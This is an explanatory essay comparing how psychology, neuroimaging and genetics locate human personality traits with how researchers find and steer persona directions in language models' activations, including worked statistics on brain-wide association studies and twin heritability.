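# Human personality and the neural self compared with persona directions in language models

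## What is being compared: human character, the neural self and persona directions

Personality is the set of lasting ways in which people differ in how they think, feel and act. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by asking people to describe themselves and one another. Neuroscientists have looked for its basis in the brain. They have also looked for the brain activity that accompanies thinking about oneself, a subject called the neural self.

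Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, display a character too: most come across as polite, helpful assistants. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal numbers that strengthen when it writes in, say, a flattering way. By adding to those numbers, they can make the writing more or less flattering. They call these patterns persona vectors or persona directions. We need to be clear about what each field measures before we can ask whether human character has something comparable.

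### Traits and trait scores

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way, such as curiosity or fearfulness. A character is the whole pattern of a person's traits and values. The standard description of traits is the Big Five, whose origin Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Genomics*, recount. Human languages contain thousands of words for personality, but people's ratings on those words go together: anxious people tend also to be fearful, and organized people tend to work hard. In the mid-twentieth century psychologists used these correlations to condense the vocabulary, and the effort led to five broad dimensions:

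- extraversion (being sociable and assertive, and often in good spirits)
- agreeableness (compassion, respectfulness, trust)
- conscientiousness (organization, productivity, responsibility)
- neuroticism (anxiety, depression, volatile emotions)
- openness to experience (curiosity, imagination, a feeling for beauty)

Each dimension is a continuum, so an introvert is someone who scores low on extraversion. Each dimension also divides into narrower traits, which divide further, down to habits like enjoying poetry. Schwaba and colleagues warn against treating the five dimensions as the ground truth. Traits group differently in other languages and cultures, humour falls outside the scheme, and anger combines low agreeableness with high neuroticism.

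Psychologists usually measure traits by questionnaire. An item for conscientiousness might read "I leave my room in a mess", with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreement suggests low conscientiousness, so the scorer reverses the answer before averaging it with the answers to the other items.

The average means little until someone compares it with other people's. Suppose Anna scores 3.8 out of 5 for conscientiousness in a population whose mean is 3.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.4. She is one standard deviation above the mean, so if the scores follow a bell curve, she is more conscientious than about 84% of the population. The same answers would put her below about 84% of a group of air traffic controllers who average 4.2 with the same spread. Because a trait score describes a person relative to others, a study that correlates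 such scores with brain measures can only detect what differs between people. It will miss anything that all brains share, even if no one could have a character without it.

### Having a trait, judging oneself to have it and seeing it in others

A stingy man may believe that he is generous. Stinginess is his trait, while his mistaken belief is part of his self-representation, the information he holds about himself. His sister, who knows him well, represents him as stingy. The trait, his self-representation and his sister's representation of him are separate, and the brain could handle each differently.

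Research can easily confuse a trait with a person's judgement of their own character, because the most common measure of a trait is self-judgement. This practice has a fair defence, since Schwaba and colleagues note that ratings by friends and family tend to give results similar to those of self-report. But agreement between the measures does not make self-judgement the same thing as the trait. When a volunteer in a scanner decides whether the word "generous" describes her, the scan records her brain activity during that judgement, which may not include whatever makes her generous.

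The same care applies to language models. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, rewrote the self-report items of a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as scenarios before scoring models on it, because what a model writes about its own traits often differs from how it behaves. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, computed one direction for a model's own altruism and another for the altruism it predicts in other players. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, studied representations of third parties, using millions of ratings that volunteers gave to fictional characters such as Severus Snape. They point out that these ratings capture the shared structure of human impressions and don't establish the characters' "true" dispositions.

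### What functional MRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or functional MRI, is the main tool for observing activity in the healthy human brain. It detects nerve cell activity indirectly, by measuring blood oxygen. When the cells in a patch of brain become more active, they use more oxygen, and within about two seconds the blood supply delivers more than they need. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, put the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen use at 10–15%. The extra oxygen-rich blood strengthens the magnetic signal, typically by less than 1%, with a peak four to six seconds after the activity. Researchers usually compare the signal between two conditions, such as judging oneself and judging someone else, and map where it differs.

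The maps are coarse because a scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and gives one value for each box at each moment. According to Weldon and Olman (2020), in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, a typical voxel measures 2–4 millimetres along each side, and the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, holds roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a voxel filled with cortex contains between 400,000 and 3.2 million neurons. Analysts can recover some finer information from the pattern across many voxels, such as the orientation of lines a person is viewing. But if two intermingled groups of cells in a voxel did opposite jobs, the voxel's value could be the same whichever group was more active.

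The meaning of a change in the signal is also less certain than the coloured maps suggest. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, argued that the signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and that stronger scanners are unlikely to fix this because the problem lies in how brain circuits work. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen use separately from the signal in 40 volunteers. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that is more active at rest and during inward-directed thought, and that is important to research on the self. Koc and colleagues add that air in the sinuses can wipe out the signal from the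 orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in emotion and thought.

Functional connectivity is a different use of the same signal. While a person lies in the scanner with no task, the signal drifts up and down in slow waves, each lasting more than ten seconds. Researchers call two regions functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together. This correlation does not establish that a nerve tract joins the regions or that one drives the other, and small head movements can produce a similar correlation.

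### Activations, persona directions and steering

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To choose the next token, it passes a long list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The list at a given layer is the model's activation there. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model studied by Sun and Zhang and by Geng and colleagues, has 28 layers, and its activation has 3,584 numbers at the layer they used.

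Researchers can read each of these numbers exactly and overwrite any of them, which no brain scanner allows. But a single number rarely stands for anything as recognizable as kindness. Researchers can treat the full list as the coordinates of a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. A persona direction is an arrow in that space that tracks a trait or a role.

Several papers from 2026 find such arrows by much the same recipe. Sun and Zhang's direction for altruism shows the steps:

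1. They had a language model write 50 moral dilemmas, on matters such as giving to charity and helping a colleague.
2. They put each dilemma to Qwen under ten different instructions, five that called for altruistic answers and five that called for the reverse.
3. Another model rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored less.
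4. They recorded the activations for each answer, averaged them over its tokens, and subtracted the mean of the non-altruistic answers from the mean of the altruistic ones.

The general formula, as Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, use it, is

v = (mean of h(x) over the responses x that show the trait) − (mean of h(x) over the responses x that do not)

where h(x) is the activation at one layer, averaged over the tokens of response x, and v is the persona direction. Because both sets of responses answer the same questions, whatever comes from the questions largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is mostly the difference in manner. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, average activations in a similar way for whole roles.

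Zeng and colleagues contrast responses that express a trait with responses that do not, while Geng and colleagues contrast two opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable. The resulting directions can differ because a response may lack joy without being miserable.

With v in hand, a researcher can measure a new response by projection. This means multiplying the response's activation h by v coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products, written h · v. Dividing by the length of v gives the position of the response along the arrow. Steering uses the same arrow to change behaviour. While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h with

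h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative α pushes away from it.

For example, suppose a model's activation has only two numbers. Two cheerful responses have activations (5, 4) and (7, 6), with mean (6, 5), and two flat responses have (1, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (3, 1). The direction for cheerfulness is v = (6, 5) − (3, 1) = (3, 4), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A new response with activation (4, 2) has a projection onto v of (4 × 3 + 2 × 4) ÷ 5 = 4.

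| Activation | Coordinates | Position along v |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the cheerful responses | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Mean of the flat responses | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| New response | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| New response, steered with α = 0.5 | (5.5, 4) | 6.5 |
| New response, steered with α = −0.5 | (2.5, 0) | 1.5 |

The new response lies closer to the flat end. Steering with α = 0.5 moves it most of the way to the cheerful mean and doesn't change its component perpendicular to v. It takes an experiment to find out whether the text then becomes more cheerful or changes in other ways, because every later layer works on the altered numbers. Values of α are also hard to compare between papers, because the size of the shift depends on the length of v as well. Zeng and colleagues use values up to 2.5, and Sun and Zhang use values from −5 to 5.

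Two features of the method matter when comparing models with people. First, a projection measures where a response falls between two sets of responses, which in these papers come from the same model, whereas a questionnaire measures where a person falls among other people. Second, the researchers obtain their examples by instructing the model to act in a certain way. The resulting direction may therefore capture the performance of a trait, and showing that it also underlies the character the model displays without such instructions requires further evidence.

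### Realizers and definite characters

A realizer is the internal state or mechanism whose presence makes it true that a system has a given trait or character. The realizer of a soup's saltiness is the salt dissolved in it, not the cook's adding a lot of salt, which is a cause, or the empty salt cellar beside the pot, which is good evidence. A brain measure that correlates with extraversion could likewise reflect its realizer, a cause, an effect or none of these. A realizer is localizable if one can pick it out from the rest of the system, as a region or circuit in a brain or as a direction in a model's activation space.

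A character is definite to the degree that facts inside the system determine what it is. Five criteria help in judging this, and the first is location, or whether the character can be traced to a particular part of the system. An electrician can trace a kitchen's lights going out to a blown fuse, but a city's bad traffic, though real, can't be traced to one spot in the same way.

A part that is easy to find may still be hard to separate from other functions, because it may do many jobs at once. In a shower with one dial for heat and another for flow, you can change the heat without changing the flow. If the shower has hot and cold taps instead, turning up the hot water also increases the flow.

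Causal control means that changing the supposed realizer of a trait changes the trait. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster, but pushing the speedometer needle does not, even though the needle tracks speed very well. Correlations alone cannot show whether a brain measure controls a trait or only tracks it.

Sameness across bearers, meaning that a trait is realized the same way in everyone who has it, is the most arguable of the five criteria. A pendulum clock and a quartz clock can keep the same time, and each has a definite mechanism, though the mechanisms differ. The criterion still matters, because if every extravert had a different inner arrangement, Anna's extraversion would have one realizer and her neighbour's another, but extraversion in general would have none.

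The last item on the list is stability over time and context. A stable property stays much the same in different situations and from one week to the next. A property can have an exact value at any given moment and still be unstable, like the pitch of a guitar whose pegs slip during a song.

These criteria can conflict. If anyone with access to a system can change its character by adding a few numbers, that is strong evidence of causal control, but it may also be a reason to doubt that the character is stable. Anyone judging whether a character is definite therefore has to state which criteria they are using.

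The comparison raises the questions of whether human character has a physical basis that can be located in the brain, and whether a person's character is more or less definite than a language model's. Researchers can read a model's activations exactly, but the usual brain scan averages over hundreds of thousands of cells and several seconds. If researchers find no localized basis for human character in such scans, it may not exist, or it may be too fine for the scanner to detect.

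## Brain scans compared across people: associations with personality and predictions of it

If a scanner can detect the realizer of a trait, people who differ in the trait should also differ in their scans. To look for such differences, researchers scan a large group, give everyone a personality questionnaire and correlate the two sets of results. This is usually called a brain-wide association study. Its basic result is a correlation, r, from −1 to 1. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variance and one of 0.1 for 1%.

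### Brain structure

Brain structure is an obvious place to start because the shape of a brain, like a personality trait, lasts for years. Most studies measure grey matter, the tissue that contains the bodies of nerve cells. In the cortex, grey matter forms a folded sheet, and researchers record its thickness, surface area, or volume, which is roughly thickness multiplied by area.

Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, collected the published studies that related these measures to the Big Five. Their search ran to March 2020 and found 70 studies of grey-matter volume, 20 of cortical thickness and 9 of surface area. The results were inconsistent. Of the 51 studies of neuroticism and grey-matter volume, only 19 reported a significant association in any particular region. (A result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time.)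 For extraversion, some studies found more grey matter in extraverts and others found less in the same regions, including the orbitofrontal cortex. *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions* lists a similar conflict over neuroticism. A study of 116 people linked the trait to a larger volume in the left middle temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, while a study of 507 people linked it to a smaller one.

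Chen and Canli then pooled the results in a meta-analysis, but only for grey-matter volume, because too few studies of thickness and area met their conditions. They had 11 to 18 studies for each trait, and no region showed a robust association with any of the five. They found that the disagreements between studies were not explained by the participants' age or sex, the strength of the scanner or the quality of the study.

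The meta-analysis is limited evidence because it pooled only 11 studies and used the peak locations they had published, not the scans themselves. An earlier meta-analysis of extraversion, by Lai and colleagues, found several regions that correlated with the trait. Chen and Canli attribute the difference to which studies each team included and to their own newer software. An association that appears or disappears with such choices is a poor basis for a theory.

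### Two samples of about 1,100 people

One large study is much better than a pool of small studies that used different scanners and methods. The Human Connectome Project, an American database of healthy young adults, made such a study possible. Riccelli and colleagues analysed its first 507 participants. *Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality* (Owens, Hyatt and colleagues, 2019) repeated the analysis on the next 597 and then on all 1,104.

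Owens and colleagues tested whether traits were associated with the thickness, area, volume and amount of folding of the cortex. Their software models the cortex as a surface and tests the association at every point on it. It then joins neighbouring points that pass a lenient threshold into clusters, and keeps the clusters that are larger than chance would be likely to produce.

The study found brain clusters associated with each of the five traits. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the top and side of the frontal lobe that helps with planning and self-control, tended to be thicker in people high in neuroticism and thinner in people high in openness. Both results appeared in each half of the sample. No result for extraversion or agreeableness appeared in both halves, although the halves came from the same population and were scanned on the same machine.

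The associations were weak. Owens and colleagues summarize their strength with a ratio of 0.01 to 0.02, which depends on the units of the questionnaire and is not a correlation. Converting their p-values gives a correlation of about 0.14, or 2% of the variance, at the most significant point in any of their maps, which was for neuroticism. This is probably an overestimate, because the strongest result among many thousands of points is usually inflated by chance.

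Some of the clusters also depended on how Owens and colleagues set up the analysis. In the main version, they held the other four traits constant so that a cluster for conscientiousness would not merely reflect neuroticism. Conscientious and neurotic people then both had a thicker dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is odd because the two traits correlate at −0.40. The result for conscientiousness disappeared without this adjustment, and Owens and colleagues suspect that the adjustment may have produced it.

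A year later, a study of nearly the same size found almost no associations between personality and brain scans. In *Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits*, Avinun, Israel and colleagues (2020) scanned 1,107 students at Duke University, aged 18 to 22. The students were unrelated, whereas most participants in the Human Connectome Project were twins or siblings. The Duke students also filled in a 240-item questionnaire, compared with 60 items in the earlier study.

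Avinun and colleagues averaged cortical thickness and area within each of 31 regions instead of testing every point on the cortex. They added the volumes of eight deeper structures, 24 measures of white matter (the fibres that connect regions) and four whole-brain totals, for a total of 98 measures and, with five traits, 490 tests. The only association they found was between lower conscientiousness and a larger surface area in the superior temporal gyrus, a fold near the ear, and they advise caution even about this one. By Chen and Canli's account, it explained 0.44% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.07. The results were much the same when Avinun and colleagues looked at narrower traits, tested whether the associations differed between men and women, and divided the cortex differently.

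Two samples of the same size could lead to such different reports partly because the studies used different units of analysis. If an association covers only a small part of a region, averaging over the whole region can hide it, and a point-by-point search would be more likely to find it.

Another reason is that the teams corrected differently for the number of tests they ran. Owens and colleagues corrected for the many points on the surface, but not for testing five traits against four measures. With 20 combinations of trait and measure and a 5% error rate, we should expect one or two to contain a false cluster. The team found clusters in 17, too many for this alone to explain. The lenient threshold for joining points may have added more false clusters, and with a stricter one the team found fewer and smaller clusters.

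The two teams' results differ more than their conclusions do. Owens and colleagues think personality reflects many small effects spread through the brain, and Avinun and colleagues think any effects are likely to be very small. Neither study found a region whose size or thickness is much use for judging a person's character.

### Why small samples produce large correlations

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, explained why older studies reported so many strong associations if the true ones are this weak. They used three of the largest collections of brain scans: the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, with 11,874 children aged 9 and 10; the Human Connectome Project, with 1,200 young adults; and UK Biobank, with 35,735 middle-aged and older adults.

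In the 3,928 children with the cleanest scans, the researchers correlated cortical thickness and functional connectivity with 41 measures, mostly of cognitive ability and mental health. The median size of the roughly 11 million correlations was 0.01, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest that held up in a second group of children was 0.16. In equal-sized groups from the three collections, the correlations between connectivity and cognitive ability were about as weak in adults as in children.

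None of these outcomes was a Big Five score, so we can apply the numbers to personality only by analogy. The analogy seems fair. The one association that Avinun and colleagues found is about the size we would expect from Marek and colleagues' results. Marek and colleagues also found weaker associations for mental health questionnaires than for cognitive tests, and a personality inventory is also a questionnaire.

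A little arithmetic shows how many people it takes to detect correlations of this size. In a sample of n people, chance scatters a weak correlation around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed correlation has to lie at least 1.96 of these standard deviations from zero. To clear that bar in 80% of studies, the usual target for statistical power, the true correlation has to lie a further 0.84 above it. So r must be about 2.8/√n, which means that

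n ≈ (2.8 / r)²

| True correlation | Share of variance | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | about 200 |
| 0.10 | 1% | about 780 |
| 0.06 | 0.36% | about 2,180 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | about 3,140 |

Halving the correlation quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. The table assumes a single test, chosen in advance. For a correlation of 0.06, Marek and colleagues get nearly the same number as the table, 2,200 people, but 9,500 once they correct for searching the whole brain. The median brain-imaging study has about 25 participants.

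Small studies miss weak associations and also produce strong, false ones. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and the thickness of some brain region is 0.05, and 1,000 laboratories each test it in 25 people. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to count as significant. Around 56 laboratories will reach that by chance, and about 14 of those will have the wrong sign. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers will mostly see correlations at least eight times as large as the true one. A later team that tries to confirm one of them will almost certainly fail.

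Marek and colleagues produced this effect with real data by repeatedly drawing small groups from their large sample. With 25 people in a group, the 99% confidence interval around a correlation was ±0.52, and two groups could support opposite conclusions. About 5% of significant associations replicated in samples of fewer than 500 people, compared with 25% when each group had nearly 2,000. A stricter significance threshold, the usual remedy for false positives, made replication less likely because only the most exaggerated correlations could pass it.

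### Predicting a trait from functional connectivity

The studies described so far each looked at one brain feature at a time. If a trait depends on many weak influences spread across the brain, combining them makes more sense. Researchers do this by training a statistical model to predict people's trait scores from their brain scans, then testing it on people whose data weren't used in training.

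Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, did so with 884 participants in the Human Connectome Project. Each had spent about an hour in the scanner at rest. The main analysis went as follows:

1. They divided the cortex into 360 areas and averaged the signal within each. Then they correlated every area with every other, which gave 64,620 connections per person.
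2. They set one family aside. Relatives resemble each other, so a model trained on one sister might do well on another without having learned anything about personality in general.
3. In everyone else, they removed the part of the trait score that age, sex, handedness, intelligence, brain size, head movement and a change in the scanning software could account for.
4. They kept the connections that correlated with the trait at a significance level of 1%. About 650 would pass this filter by chance even if none had any real association.
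5. They fitted a weight for each remaining connection, using a method that holds the weights down to limit the fitting of noise. A person's predicted score is the weighted sum of his or her connections, plus a constant.
6. They applied the weights to the family they had set aside, and repeated the procedure until every family had had a turn.
7. They compared the predicted scores with the real ones. To learn how well a model could do by luck, they also ran the whole procedure 1,000 times with the scores shuffled among people.

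Of the five traits, the method predicted only openness better than chance, with a correlation of 0.24 between predicted and actual scores. The same method predicted scores on a short intelligence test with a correlation of 0.26. Its predictions for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness were unstable and could change a good deal between scanning sessions. Its predictions for extraversion were somewhat better, but not good enough to rule out chance.

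A correlation of 0.24 means that if you picked two people at random, the model would correctly say which was the more open about 58% of the time. It is less useful for estimating anyone's score. Dubois and colleagues measured this by comparing the model's squared errors with those of someone who guesses the average for everybody. The model reduced them by 2.4%. If openness scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as conscientiousness did in Anna's population, the typical error falls from 0.400 to 0.395. (This improvement is smaller than the square of 0.24, because a correlation doesn't penalize predictions for being too high, too low or too spread out.)

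Even this modest success is tentative. Dubois and colleagues ran 36 analyses for each trait, combining three ways of cleaning the data, two ways of aligning the brains, three kinds of model and two scanning sessions. They reported all 36, and the results for openness were the most consistent. But they did not correct the final result for the number of traits and methods they had tried, and they called for a replication in a separate dataset with the method fixed in advance.

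Testing such models on new people is important. Marek and colleagues trained similar models on connectivity or cortical thickness to predict cognitive ability and mental health, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 in the children used for training to 0.17 in new children. The best models did improve on single connections. For crystallized intelligence, which covers vocabulary and other learned knowledge, the highest correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection.

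Dubois and colleagues suggest that such studies need at least about 500 people, while Marek and colleagues say they need thousands. The argument for the smaller number is that a combined prediction can be much stronger than any of its parts. By the formula above, someone with a finished model needs only about 140 new people to confirm a correlation of 0.24.

The problem arises earlier, in training the model. Marek and colleagues found that models trained on small samples often failed in new people, and that the models' weights still varied between samples of nearly 2,000 people. I think both sides are partly right, but about different goals. A few hundred people may be enough to show that some prediction is possible, but far too few to show which connections it relies on. Knowing those connections matters more for locating a trait in the brain.

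### Getting more from each person

Recruiting thousands of people is expensive, and there are other ways to make a weak association easier to find. One is to measure more precisely. Random error in either the scan or the questionnaire dilutes a correlation, according to the formula

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the scan × reliability of the questionnaire)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1 and says how consistent a measure is when repeated. Marek and colleagues put the reliability of functional connectivity at 0.39 in UK Biobank, where people spent six minutes in the scanner at rest, and at 0.79 in the Human Connectome Project, where they spent an hour. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.10 and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8. The shorter scan would then show a correlation of 0.056, and detecting it would take about 2,500 people. With the longer scan the correlation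 would be 0.080, and about 1,240 people would do. The two projects differ in more than scan length, so these figures are only a rough guide. Dubois and colleagues saw a similar benefit within one dataset, where combining both sessions gave better predictions than using either alone.

Better questionnaires help in the same way. Dubois and colleagues based each Big Five score on only 12 items. When they combined the five scores into two broader ones, the model's predictions of the one that drew mostly on openness had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual scores, and the improvement over guessing the average rose from 2.4% to 5%. They also recommend adding ratings by people who know the participant well and observations of everyday behaviour. A person who wants to seem open-minded can answer a questionnaire accordingly, and repeating the questionnaire will not correct for that.

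But more precise measurement can help only to a limited extent. In the ABCD Study, the reliability of connectivity was 0.48. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.06 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.10. Perfect instruments would make such an association much easier to detect, but it would still explain only 1% of the variance. Better measurement would help even less for brain structure, because scanners already measure cortical thickness with a reliability above 0.96. Noisy scans therefore cannot explain why studies of thickness find so little.

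Another option, which Dubois and colleagues suggest, is to recruit people with a wider range of trait scores, perhaps including some with personality disorders. If a study doubled the spread of the trait and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of 0.05 would become almost 0.10, and the study would need only about a quarter as many participants. The correlation in the general population would still be 0.05, though.

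Scans of the brain at rest may miss differences that appear only in certain situations. A fearful person and a calm one may have similar brain activity while they lie still, and differ only when something frightens them. Dubois and colleagues propose showing people a film instead. So far, the general evidence that tasks help is not encouraging. Marek and colleagues related 86 comparisons between task conditions in the Human Connectome Project to 39 measures of behaviour, and the correlations were about as weak as those from the resting brain. But they used whatever tasks the project had already collected, and a task chosen to provoke a particular trait might produce stronger correlations.

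### What comparing people can show

The large studies provide good evidence that no large region's average thickness or area has more than a small association with a Big Five trait, at least in young adults. If the thickness of one of Avinun and colleagues' regions had explained 4% of the variance in a trait, a correlation of 0.20, they would almost certainly have found it with their 1,107 people, even with the strictest correction for 490 tests. They would have missed a correlation of 0.10 about seven times in ten. There is therefore much less evidence about associations that explain 1% or less, and a great many of these could still add up to something substantial.

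These findings do not rule out a basis for traits in the brain. A voxel can contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, and a difference in how they connect need not change the thickness of the cortex or the average signal. The method also compares the same location in everyone, which works badly if the same function is located in different places in different people's brains. If every participant used the same circuit to feel anxiety and differed only in which experiences activate it, the circuit's size might not correlate with neuroticism at all.

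The Big Five may be part of the problem. Chen and Canli point out that categories drawn from everyday language need not correspond neatly to biological systems. Two people can get the same neuroticism score when one is mostly anxious and the other mostly irritable. If anxiety and irritability have different neural bases, a single score for both will correlate weakly with each basis.

Successful predictions need to be interpreted with similar care, because a model will use any information that improves them. In Dubois and colleagues' sample, people who scored lower on openness moved their heads more in the scanner. Head movement alters measures of connectivity, so a model could have predicted openness partly by detecting movement. By chance, participants scanned before a 2013 software change that affected the images also scored slightly lower on openness. The researchers adjusted for both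 problems, but such adjustments can't correct for problems that researchers haven't noticed.

Even without any of these problems, the model would have found a marker of openness, which may or may not be its realizer. The connections it relies on could be a consequence of openness, for instance if curious people spend their time differently and their brains adapt. Dubois and colleagues say they were looking for predictions, not causes. They think even far more accurate predictions from brain scans would probably not explain the mechanisms of personality.

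Correlations across people don't show whether brain features control personality. Marek and colleagues note that studies of brain injury, and studies that scan the same people before and after a treatment, often find larger effects with far fewer participants. These studies can track how a person changes when their brain changes, which comparing different people at rest cannot do.

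## Twin studies and genome-wide searches

A difference between two people's brains could cause the difference in their personalities or result from it. Genes avoid part of this problem, because being extraverted can't change the DNA sequence a person inherited. Genes cause traits, but they aren't the brain mechanisms that make up those traits. Still, a trait with a simple basis in the brain might also have a simple genetic basis, and researchers hoped the genes would lead them to the mechanism.

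### How twin studies estimate heritability

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes are the likely reason.

Heritability, written h², is the share of the variance in a trait that genetic differences account for. Let c² be the share that comes from growing up in the same home. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

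r (identical) = h² + c²

r (fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c² and leaves half of h², so

h² = 2 × (r identical − r fraternal)

Suppose the extraversion scores of identical twins correlate at 0.45 and those of fraternal twins at 0.25. Heritability is twice the difference, 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, and the shared home accounts for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. The remaining 0.55 covers whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ, including friends, illnesses, chance and errors in the questionnaire. The model assumes that genetic effects add up, and that identical twins don't have more similar upbringings than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

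In their review, Schwaba and colleagues put the heritability of personality traits at about 30–60%. Growing up in the same home typically has no detectable effect on these traits. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, cite a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 people that estimated heritability at 40%, and note that twin studies tend to give higher estimates than studies of adoptees and other relatives.

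Heritability, like a trait score, describes differences within a population, so a heritability of 40% does not mean that genes supply 40% of Anna's conscientiousness. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of fingers. Genes cause a hand to develop five fingers, but much of the variation in finger number comes from accidents with power tools and machines. Heritability can therefore be low for a trait that depends heavily on genes. It can also be high when genes affect a trait through people's surroundings. If people with a genetic taste for thrills seek out risky surroundings that change them further, a twin study will count the whole effect as genetic.

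### Why the candidate genes failed

In the late 1990s researchers began to measure DNA directly. Reading it was expensive, so they tested a few variants that seemed biologically relevant. They often studied the gene for the serotonin transporter, which regulates a chemical messenger that anti-anxiety drugs also target. According to Schwaba and colleagues, the samples were small, researchers only sometimes corrected for the number of variants they tested, and nearly all the findings failed to replicate. Large meta-analyses later confirmed that most were false positives.

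We can now calculate how little chance these studies had of detecting a real effect. *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest search so far. Among the variants linked to extraversion, the median effect of one copy was 0.009 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. Even if half of all copies in the population were this variant, it would explain only 0.004% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.006. Detecting it would take about 190,000 people by the power formula used earlier for brain scans, even if the researcher had picked the right variant in advance.

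### How a genome-wide search works

A genome-wide association study gives up on picking variants in advance and tests millions of them. Most are single-letter differences, places in the DNA where some people have, say, an A and others a G. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Researchers collect DNA and questionnaire scores from many groups of people.
2. At each place, they count how many copies of one version a person has: none, one or two.
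3. They test whether the trait score rises or falls with the count, holding age, sex and ancestry constant.
4. They keep the variants with a p-value below 0.00000005, which is the usual 5% divided by a million.
5. They group neighbouring results into one location, or locus.

The last step is necessary because people inherit DNA in blocks. A variant can correlate with a trait just because it sits near one that affects it, so a significant locus marks a stretch of DNA, and the responsible gene often remains uncertain.

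Differences in ancestry can also create misleading correlations. If a variant is common in a region whose culture discourages openness, it will correlate with openness without affecting it. Statistical controls reduce this problem, and comparing siblings removes it, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies at random.

### What the searches found

*A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* (Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues, 2024) combined data from about 224,000 American veterans in the Million Veteran Program with earlier data. The 2025 study pooled data from 46 groups of participants, with 611,000 to 1.14 million people for each trait.

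| Trait | Loci in 2024 | Independent variants in 2025 | People in 2025 | Variance that common variants explain (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 208 | 703 | 1,136,711 | 8.3% |
| Extraversion | 14 | 258 | 662,617 | 9.3% |
| Agreeableness | 3 | 39 | 611,037 | 4.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 131 | 641,167 | 7.1% |
| Openness | 7 | 126 | 611,985 | 7.4% |

The counts reflect the size of the studies more than the traits. The count for conscientiousness rose from 2 loci to 131 variants in a year because the sample grew, and more would be found in a larger one. The consortium estimates that about 16,000 common variants independently affect the average trait. When the finished study came out, its lead author told DeJong that "there is no single 'personality gene'" (*New study finds the DNA of personality is linked to life outcomes*, 2026).

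A polygenic index is a single score that adds up a person's genetic variants, weighted by their estimated effects. In people outside the original search, the index explained from 1.0% of the variance in agreeableness to 3.6% in extraversion. It predicted differences between fraternal twins as accurately as differences between strangers, so the personality results are unlikely to be a by-product of ancestry or upbringing. For educational attainment, prediction within families is only about 60% as strong as prediction between strangers.

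The variants affect how others see people as well as how people see themselves. In Estonia, friends or relatives also rated some of the participants, and the genetic influences on self-ratings and on ratings by others correlated at 0.84 on average.

### The gap between 10% and 40%

Across studies, common variants account for about 10% of the variance in a trait, far below the twin estimates. Geneticists call the difference "missing heritability." Some of it probably comes from rare variants, which these searches hardly measure.

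Questionnaire error may also explain part of the gap between twin and genome-wide estimates. Schwaba and colleagues estimate that with perfect questionnaires, the common variants would explain 10.5–16.2% of the variation. But error lowers twin estimates too, so correcting both would leave much of the gap. The correction narrows it mainly where the genome-wide searches used shorter and cruder questionnaires than the twin studies did.

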